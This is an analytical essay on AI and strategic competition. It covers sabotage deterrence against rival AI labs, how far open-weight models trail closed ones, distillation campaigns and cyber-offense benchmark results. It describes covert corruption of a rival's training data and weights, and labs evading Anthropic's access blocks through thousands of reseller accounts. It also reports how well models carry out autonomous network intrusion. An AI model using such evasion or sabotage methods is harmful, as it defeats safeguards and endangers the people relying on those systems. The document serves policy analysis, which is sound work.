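Near-perfect results may also not be good enough, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of five submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of destroying them all. With 100 mobile launchers and a 99 per cent chance against each, its chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent. The chances might not be independent, since a new detection method that finds one submarine may find them all, but an attacker could hardly be sure of that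 beforehand.

A missile defence would likewise have to stop nearly every warhead. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the American Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s failed to produce an impenetrable shield despite heavy investment. Deception might even make retaliation more likely, because commanders who cannot trust what their screens show may prefer to launch early.

This is nevertheless the only direct route by which AI could give one nuclear power a strategic monopoly over another. A capability that falls short could still do harm, because a state that merely fears for its submarines may build more warheads or put its forces on higher alert. Publishing a general-purpose model would add little to the risk of such an attack, because few states have the sensors and precise long-range weapons it needs.

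### Deterrence by sabotage

States may act to stop a rival from gaining a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage any AI project that came close to achieving one, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

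"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating measures a state could take against a rival's AI lab. Spies would first read the lab's internal messages to learn what it is training. Agents or hackers would then covertly corrupt the training data, the weights or the machines so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally a wider war. Because training runs often go wrong on their own, the victim might not notice the covert sabotage.

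Hendrycks and colleagues consider a project almost impossible to protect. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. They therefore believe that this form of deterrence already exists and that governments only need to recognise it. To keep it stable, they recommend inspections, data centres far from cities and a clear understanding of which act would provoke which response.

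The main objection is that a rival would not know when to strike. A nuclear missile launch is a distinct event that satellites can see, but Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1 to 26 per cent over six months, and outsiders know this only because Anthropic published the figure. Beijing would have to decide whether to attack at 26 per cent, at 60, or when somebody reports that the model has begun to improve without help. Attacking too early would risk a war over a commercial product, but by the time Beijing was certain, the project might already have succeeded.

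Secrecy makes the judgement harder. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected the systems that matter to be kept for internal use, and a large data centre looks much the same from above whether it is serving customers or training the next model. Inspections would help, but governments would have to agree to them while competing with each other. Sabotage may only delay a project, since its owner can keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere.

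The historical evidence that states reliably act in time is limited. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders accepted a new nuclear power because they thought an attack would be worse. A state might make the same choice about a rival's AI project, particularly if the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

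Publishing a model's weights would change this form of deterrence in two ways. Once thousands of computers hold copies, bombing the developer's data centre cannot take the model away from anyone. An attacker would also have less reason to try, because it could download the model.

### Why adoption may matter more than invention

Even without sabotage, a leading state still has to put its invention to use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. Germany led in much of chemistry before the First World War, but Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to work in many trades.

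In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that whether a military adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much the organisation has to change. The Royal Navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build a new kind of warfare around it. By this reasoning, the country with the best AI model gains little military power if its armed forces use it only for routine work such as writing reports.

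In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the development and adoption of AI products. They expect adoption to be slow, especially where a mistake can kill someone, because people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to rearrange whole buildings around the new motors.

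If these writers are right, turning an AI capability into military power will usually take longer than a lead of a few months lasts, and a state that uses a slightly older model widely can beat one that barely uses the newest. In that case, open-weight models matter for military power because they let many units, firms and universities experiment without permission. This removes only one obstacle. A state still needs trained staff, usable data and commanders willing to change their plans.

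Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* applies similar reasoning to American policy, arguing that export controls can delay a rival but no longer determine who leads in AI, and that lasting strength comes from being the place where engineers and allied governments want to build. Its evidence includes Chinese models' 41 per cent share of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Downloads are not the same as products or revenue, as the article admits, and they are even weaker evidence of whether an army fights better.

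### What armed forces do with open weights

The best-known early case is a tool called ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the military's Academy of Military Science, had built it on an early version of Meta's Llama and trained it further to answer military questions. They intended it to help with intelligence work and operational decisions. The underlying model had 13 billion parameters and was small and well behind the frontier even then.

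Chinese military users have since turned to DeepSeek, including for the swarms of unmanned vehicles described in Anthropic's policy paper. In October 2025 Reuters reported a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same work. The system would save a great deal of time if its assessments were good, but the claim does not show that a commander used them or that a force using them would win.

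Both cases fit the theory that adoption matters, because the researchers took models they could obtain and adapted them to military work. But they are weak evidence that publishing the models changed the balance of power, since Beijing did not need a public release to get DeepSeek's models. The release of Llama more clearly helped China, since no Chinese company had produced it, though Chinese labs have long since published better models.

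The American case for open weights is mainly about control. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Pentagon can run an open-weight model on its own classified infrastructure without certifying an outside model developer. Several contractors can compete to maintain the model and retrain it as conditions change. CSIS compares this with aircraft maintenance. In a programme worth nearly $70 billion, the US Army turned down a bid $3.6 billion cheaper and chose a company that would hand over the technical data needed for repairs.

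James Marks, a retired major general who commanded the Army Intelligence Center, makes a similar argument in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026). He warns that the provider of a closed model can change its rules or restrict access overnight, and that no commander would accept such a single point of failure in a weapon. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War in early 2026 gave a real example of this concern. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) concludes that governments control AI best when they hold the weights.

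Grogan's further claim that open models have already reached the frontier is harder to accept, because Raschka still measured a gap of about three months in December. Armed forces may therefore have to choose between the strongest model and the one they control most fully. For a drone that has to work without a radio link, a slightly weaker model that runs on board is better. But a force looking for an unknown flaw in an enemy network may need the strongest model, because one three months behind could fail to find a flaw it can use as a weapon.

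To use a model reliably, an army needs to possess its weights, but they don't have to be published. A government could buy a private copy of a closed model's weights. CSIS thought companies were unlikely to let other contractors modify their weights, but a government that pays enough, or has the legal power to insist, might still get a copy on those terms.

### Whether a large enough gap outweighs adoption

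Hendrycks and colleagues answer the case for adoption with an analogy: a country that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Skill in using older technology would then matter little. For example, well-trained radio operators would be of little use if the enemy could switch off their radios.

A very capable AI could also do much of the work of adoption itself. The engineers in Ding's account took years to train, but a lab could run as many copies of an AI engineer as its chips allowed. The AI could rewrite old military software, design training courses and reorganise supply lines. Adoption that once took decades might take only a few years, although steel, explosives and test ranges would still take time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that during a self-sustaining acceleration, even a small difference in technical skill could lead to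 a large difference in power between companies or states.

The Aztec analogy is weaker than it seems, because Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies and the help of smallpox. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a closer comparison. It lasted four years, roughly seven to twelve times as long as a lead of four to seven months, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Part of the reason was that the United States had few bombs at first and needed time to produce more.

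AI could break with that precedent if the leader's advantage kept growing after its rivals understood what was happening. Of the routes considered here, only automated research offers a clear way for that to happen, and the best published estimate puts it below the point where it would sustain itself. That estimate is rough, and the labs hold the data that could correct it.

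## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and why

A state with a new capability can exploit it only until its rivals catch up. If those rivals rely on open-weight models, how soon they catch up depends on the lag between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put this lag at three to seven months, but they use different tests, and almost all exclude models that labs have not released.

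### Counting the months

Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model and counting the days between the two releases. Raschka did this with an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

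After that, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. Suppose a new open-weight leader appears every six months, and each is three months behind when released. The lag then climbs from three months to nine before dropping back to three, and averages six.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026), who work for Epoch AI, measured the average lag using its capabilities index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

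Index scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap so much that this method may count Kimi K2.6 as having caught up. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

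They also found an average gap of 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure alone may therefore make open-weight models seem closer than they were. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, so neither measure shows open-weight models catching up in early 2026.

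The choice of tests can change the result even more. Raschka estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models when it was released in 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, finds that a Llama model of that size took more than a year to match GPT-4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all past models by a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. A test from 2023 may be too easy to separate today's models, while one written for today's models gives nearly every model from 2023 a low score.

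### Estimates since Kimi K3

Kimi K3 led most people to lower their estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought it had reduced the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the gap at no less than four months and most likely six.

Pre-training gives a model its basic abilities, and post-training teaches it to apply them to particular tasks. Mowshowitz thinks K3 trailed the frontier by more in pre-training than in post-training. He cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind. Mowshowitz also credits many of K3's gains to its size, and expects that Moonshot won't be able to make another jump of that kind for a while.

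A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. That put it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If the score is right, K3 was poor evidence that Chinese labs had begun to catch up faster.

Estimates from the autumn vary as much. In September Mozilla estimated the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka's December estimate of 93 days is the lowest recent figure. Epoch AI found larger gaps. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at following the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, according to its page *Open-weight models*, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

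*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. On the current version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. The drop from K3's third place in July therefore reflects both a real change in standing and the changes to the index.

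The newest open-weight model seems to trail closed models by about three months on broad public tests, and more likely by five to seven months on harder practical work.

### How much ability a month is worth

A lag in months doesn't show how much more capable closed models are. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, the same as a version of GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The closed model Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, but the lag would have been the same if it had scored 80.

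One way to convert a lag in months into a gap in ability is to compare the longest tasks the models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If this length doubles every four months, a closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as an open-weight model L months behind can. A four-month lag is then a factor of 2, and a seven-month lag is a factor of about 3.4. If progress is slower, the same lag means a smaller gap in ability.

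| Lag, months | Factor if length doubles every 4 months | Factor if length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. If the lag stays at four months while the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the closed model's advantage rises from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 2. Mowshowitz makes the same point about K3. He thought it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that more was happening in each month.

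Even if open-weight and closed models improve at the same constant rate, the gap in hours between the longest tasks they can do grows. Suppose the best closed model can do 16-hour tasks and the best open-weight model 8-hour tasks. If these lengths double every four months, after a year the models can do tasks of 128 and 64 hours. The closed model's tasks are still twice as long, but the gap has grown from one working day to eight.

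Whether the lag in months or the ratio of abilities matters more depends on what a state wants to do. If it needs to reach a threshold, such as a model good enough to find a rival's submarines, the lag matters more, because it is how long the rival will take to reach the same threshold. If two states use their models against each other every day, one attacking networks and the other defending them, the ratio matters more. The ratio can grow each year, making the contest harder for the state that is behind, even if the lag stays at four months.

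### Why the real lead may be longer

Open-weight developers may train their models more for the published tests than closed developers do. In *Import AI 465*, Clark thought K3's brittleness suggested that Moonshot had tuned it around benchmarks at some cost to its general ability. Moonshot also ran its tests at K3's maximum effort setting, which according to Mowshowitz typically used many more tokens than similar tests of Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz expected the scores to overstate K3's practical ability, but only modestly.

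Private tests are a check on this because developers cannot prepare for questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Raschka's three months to nearly six. The correction may be too large, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

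Epoch AI also cites weaker results on private tests as a reason its own estimate may be too low. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, tried K3 on software projects and found it about as good as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That would put K3 roughly four to six months behind when it was released in July. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but Ball also called K3 a very good model.

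The other problem is that nearly all estimates measure the lag from the date the public can use a closed model, when the lab may already have been using it for months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without putting it on public sale. In July Mowshowitz judged that K3 was still solidly behind it, so the lag was already more than three months, not counting the time Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

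The gap between what two labs can do in private is the public lag plus the time the American lab held its model back, minus the time the Chinese lab held back its own. Suppose an American lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab publishes an equal model three months after that release, having finished it one month before publishing. The public lag is three months, but the American lab was five months ahead (3 + 3 − 1).

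Closed American labs probably hold models back longer before release than open-weight developers do. Mowshowitz argues that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was at all usable, which made the company look closer to the frontier than it was. American labs have more reasons to wait, such as safety testing and a shortage of chips to serve customers. Their lead in developing a decisive capability may therefore be several months longer than the gap between public releases, but outsiders cannot tell how much longer without the labs' internal dates.

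### Computing power

The most obvious reason American labs lead is that they have far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, roughly an eleventh as many. Yet K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored only about 2 points lower on Epoch's index. If the estimates are anywhere near right, catching up takes much less computing power than leading.

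One reason, according to Lambert, is that a follower already knows which approach worked and can concentrate on repeating it, while the leader also has to spend resources on approaches that fail. He adds that Chinese labs had fewer customers until recently, so they could devote a larger share of their chips to training. He has also heard that they have found ways around the export controls. When he joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand top-end chips, researchers at Moonshot were shocked.

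Much of the Chinese labs' computing power is outside China. A company barred from importing an Nvidia chip could still rent one in a data centre elsewhere in Asia. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such computing. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some data centres already serving Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will decide case by case.

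Moonshot is particularly exposed because it prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost access to them entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but may now need until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

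Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. A model that is three months behind on release day and remains the best open-weight model for a year will be fifteen months behind at the end, and nine on average. In practice the average would rise less, because other labs would release models in the meantime. Z.ai, for instance, released GLM-5.4 in November. It has a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5, but Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

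Chinese chips could replace some of the lost capacity. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion calculations a second) in a low-precision format, while Tom's Hardware gives 35 to 50 petaflops for Nvidia's Rubin R200, depending on the workload. A Chinese lab would need at least 18 of the Huawei chips to match the raw computing speed of one R200, before any losses from linking them together. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

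### Published methods and talent

A lab can partly make up for having fewer chips by using them efficiently, and many methods for doing so are public. Lambert traces one of them, a design called Gated Delta Networks that came largely out of academic work. It appeared in late 2024 and changed how a model keeps track of long texts. Moonshot adapted it, described its own version in a paper and built that version into K3. Alibaba's and Nvidia's recent models use related designs. Moonshot says that this and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

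Published methods help every lab, so they explain how a follower keeps up better than how it could take the lead. American labs can also read Moonshot's papers and apply the same 2.5-fold improvement to many more chips. They publish much less themselves, but a follower can still learn from their products. OpenAI showed with o1-preview in September 2024 that models could improve by reasoning at length before answering, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later.

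The skill of the people using these methods is harder to measure. After visiting Moonshot, Lambert attributed much of its success to individual execution and an unusually strong culture. That is one person's impression, but it has some support. In July he ranked the best models from Google and Meta below K3, although both companies have far more money and chips than Moonshot.

### Distillation

A Chinese lab can also distil an American model, which means sending it a large number of prompts and training its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the weaker model can learn how to approach a problem as well as what to conclude. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's answers, or generate thousands of new problems to train it on.

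Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

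Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic attributed the Moonshot campaign partly to data attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the developers. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

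In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reported that on 22 July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* reported that he also said Moonshot had gained access to restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. CyberScoop noted that he gave no details of how the government knew about the distillation.

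Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to its own changes to the model's architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims altogether and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Even if Moonshot distilled Claude, it is unclear how much it gained. Anthropic's figures are evidence that the labs collected a lot of data, but they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. Anthropic says the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this claim to defend chip controls, which would hold back its competitors. Lambert thinks distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of K3's performance. Mowshowitz, who is much more critical of Chinese labs, thinks it is clearly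 part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

The dates suggest that Fable played a limited role. Going by Raschka's figures, Fable 5 went on public sale around 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Five weeks would be enough to collect answers and use them in the last stage of post-training, but hardly enough to shape the pre-training of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Older Claude models could have helped earlier, but even at 5,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would total 17 billion tokens, and large labs pre-train on trillions.

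This also suggests why distillation may not let a follower overtake the leader. The follower can't start until it has access to the stronger model, and it has no good answer to copy when that model can't solve a problem. The stronger model may also refuse to help. Some users suggested that K3 seems weak in cybersecurity because Fable refuses such tasks, though K3 may just reason less well. Amodei likewise thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs close to the American frontier, but not past it.

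Lambert points out, however, that a student model can outperform its teacher. If a lab uses Claude to write exercises with answers that a computer can check, its own model can train on them until it finds solutions Claude never gave. This training requires a strong base model and many chips, and by that point the lab is doing most of the work itself.

Attempts to stop distillation may show how much it contributed. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that better safeguards had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, which suggests that distillation had been helping them. But the sources are anonymous, and the effect of the safeguards will be hard to separate from that of the new computing rule, which arrived at about the same time. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on remote computing would do more to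 delay the next flagship models.

### What could lengthen or close the lag

The 2026 estimates cover a period when Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips abroad and, if Anthropic is right, query Claude through resellers. Both are becoming harder. If the restrictions work, the lag on public tests could grow to the nine months that Tom's Hardware suggests, and a state that needed six months to turn a capability into a military effect would have three months to use it instead of none. The lag could shrink again if Moonshot finds enough computing power in Europe, where it has stepped up efforts to rent chips, or if Huawei's systems prove good enough.

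Restrictions on China do not affect American open-weight models. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro in December. If Kimi K4 is delayed until the middle of 2027, the best open-weight model might by then be American, and the lag between open and closed models would grow less than the lag between China and the United States. An American company could even end the lag between open and closed models immediately by publishing the weights of its best model, and a state that obtained those weights through theft could end it for itself.

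AI that speeds up AI research could give the leading labs a growing advantage. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had risen from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. A lab with fewer chips and weaker models would struggle to match this. However, in Moonshot's tests, a compiler that K3 wrote to translate code for AI chips matched or beat standard tools.

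If such progress persuades closed labs to keep their best models for their own research, it will also distort public estimates of the lag. Suppose an American lab doubles its internal lead over a Chinese lab but stops selling its newest models. The measured lag would shrink as the Chinese lab caught up with the American lab's older, public models.

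## What open-weight models can do in cyberattacks

An attacker does not need the newest model to break into a badly protected hospital. If open-weight models are several months behind closed ones, that matters less to criminals than to two great powers competing for a decisive capability. Hacking is also the field with the strongest evidence that open-weight models matter regardless of which models the closed labs have.

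Attackers use a program called an exploit to take advantage of a software flaw, or vulnerability, then move through the network to whatever they want to steal or damage. In most tests, open-weight models come closest to matching closed models at finding flaws and fall further behind on attacks with many steps.

### The British study of July 2026

The fullest public comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against closed models released at different times.

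The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

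GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

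AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

The gap in ability may still not have narrowed, because closed models were improving faster than before. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the older rate, a lag of six to ten months meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as those open models could, and at the newer rate a lag of four to seven months makes that 1.8 to 2.8 times.

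The open-weight models were much cheaper, though. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. A full run of the simulation cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, although repeated runs don't help if the model always stalls at the same step. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

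The simulation was easier than a well-defended network. It had no security software, nobody was watching for intruders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The seven-month figure is less certain than the four-month one because AISI had only a few simulations and could not tell whether a model stalled from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. Both figures may be slightly too high because AISI did not adapt its set-up to get the best out of the open-weight models.

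### The jump in closed models

AI models' hacking ability had been rising for years before this study. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that the best models could complete half of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it finished in three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also completed the attack in its best attempt.

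The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in three of ten runs. The earlier version got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial equipment. Power stations and waterworks run on such equipment, so the ability to attack it matters more for conflict between states than the ability to steal from a company.

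AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months therefore compares them with closed models from before this jump. The institute warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will make a similar jump. By July the closed models had improved again, and GPT-5.6 Sol led the simulation, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

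### The joint test of Kimi K3

Shortly before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models.

One part of the test was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a complete exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the leading US models scored 76.2 per cent on average, K3 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 24.4 per cent. At the highest level, the exploit lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The US models reached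 that level on 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none.

K3 came closer on The Last Ones:

| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (closed) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (closed) | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (open-weight) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models by July 2026 (closed) | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

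K3's lag depends on whether one looks at its average result or its best run. Its average was barely better than that of Opus 4.6, a model more than five months older. But it finished the attack once, which no model had done before April, and by that standard it was less than four months behind. Ten runs are too few to decide between the two estimates, because a model that succeeds once in ten runs could have a true success rate of anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

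Some security practitioners objected that the test understated K3's abilities. The model uses a lot of tokens, and they suspected that it reached the 100-million-token limit before it had done all it could. One added that the limit is tighter than it sounds because it also counts text the model rereads. The objection is reasonable, since a real attacker could pay for more tokens, but the limit seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0 and 20 on ExploitBench.

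The Decoder also links K3's weakness to distillation from Claude, which refuses advanced hacking requests. If so, those refusals did not hold Chinese labs back for long. Z.ai announced a much stronger hacking model less than three weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights.

### Whether an open-weight model has reached the level of Mythos Preview

Z.ai considered that model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August.

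In September, researchers at Anthropic argued that malicious hackers now had access to a model comparable to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described GLM-5.3 as able to build complete exploits without help. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference between these rates, 12 and 14 per cent, could be due to chance. By this measure, an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months.

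The rate for Mythos Preview looks low compared with the British and American test, in which the leading US models built complete exploits for about half of the flaws. The testers may have used different models, tools or token limits, so the difference between K3's zero and GLM-5.3's 12 per cent is not good evidence that open-weight models improved that much in a month.

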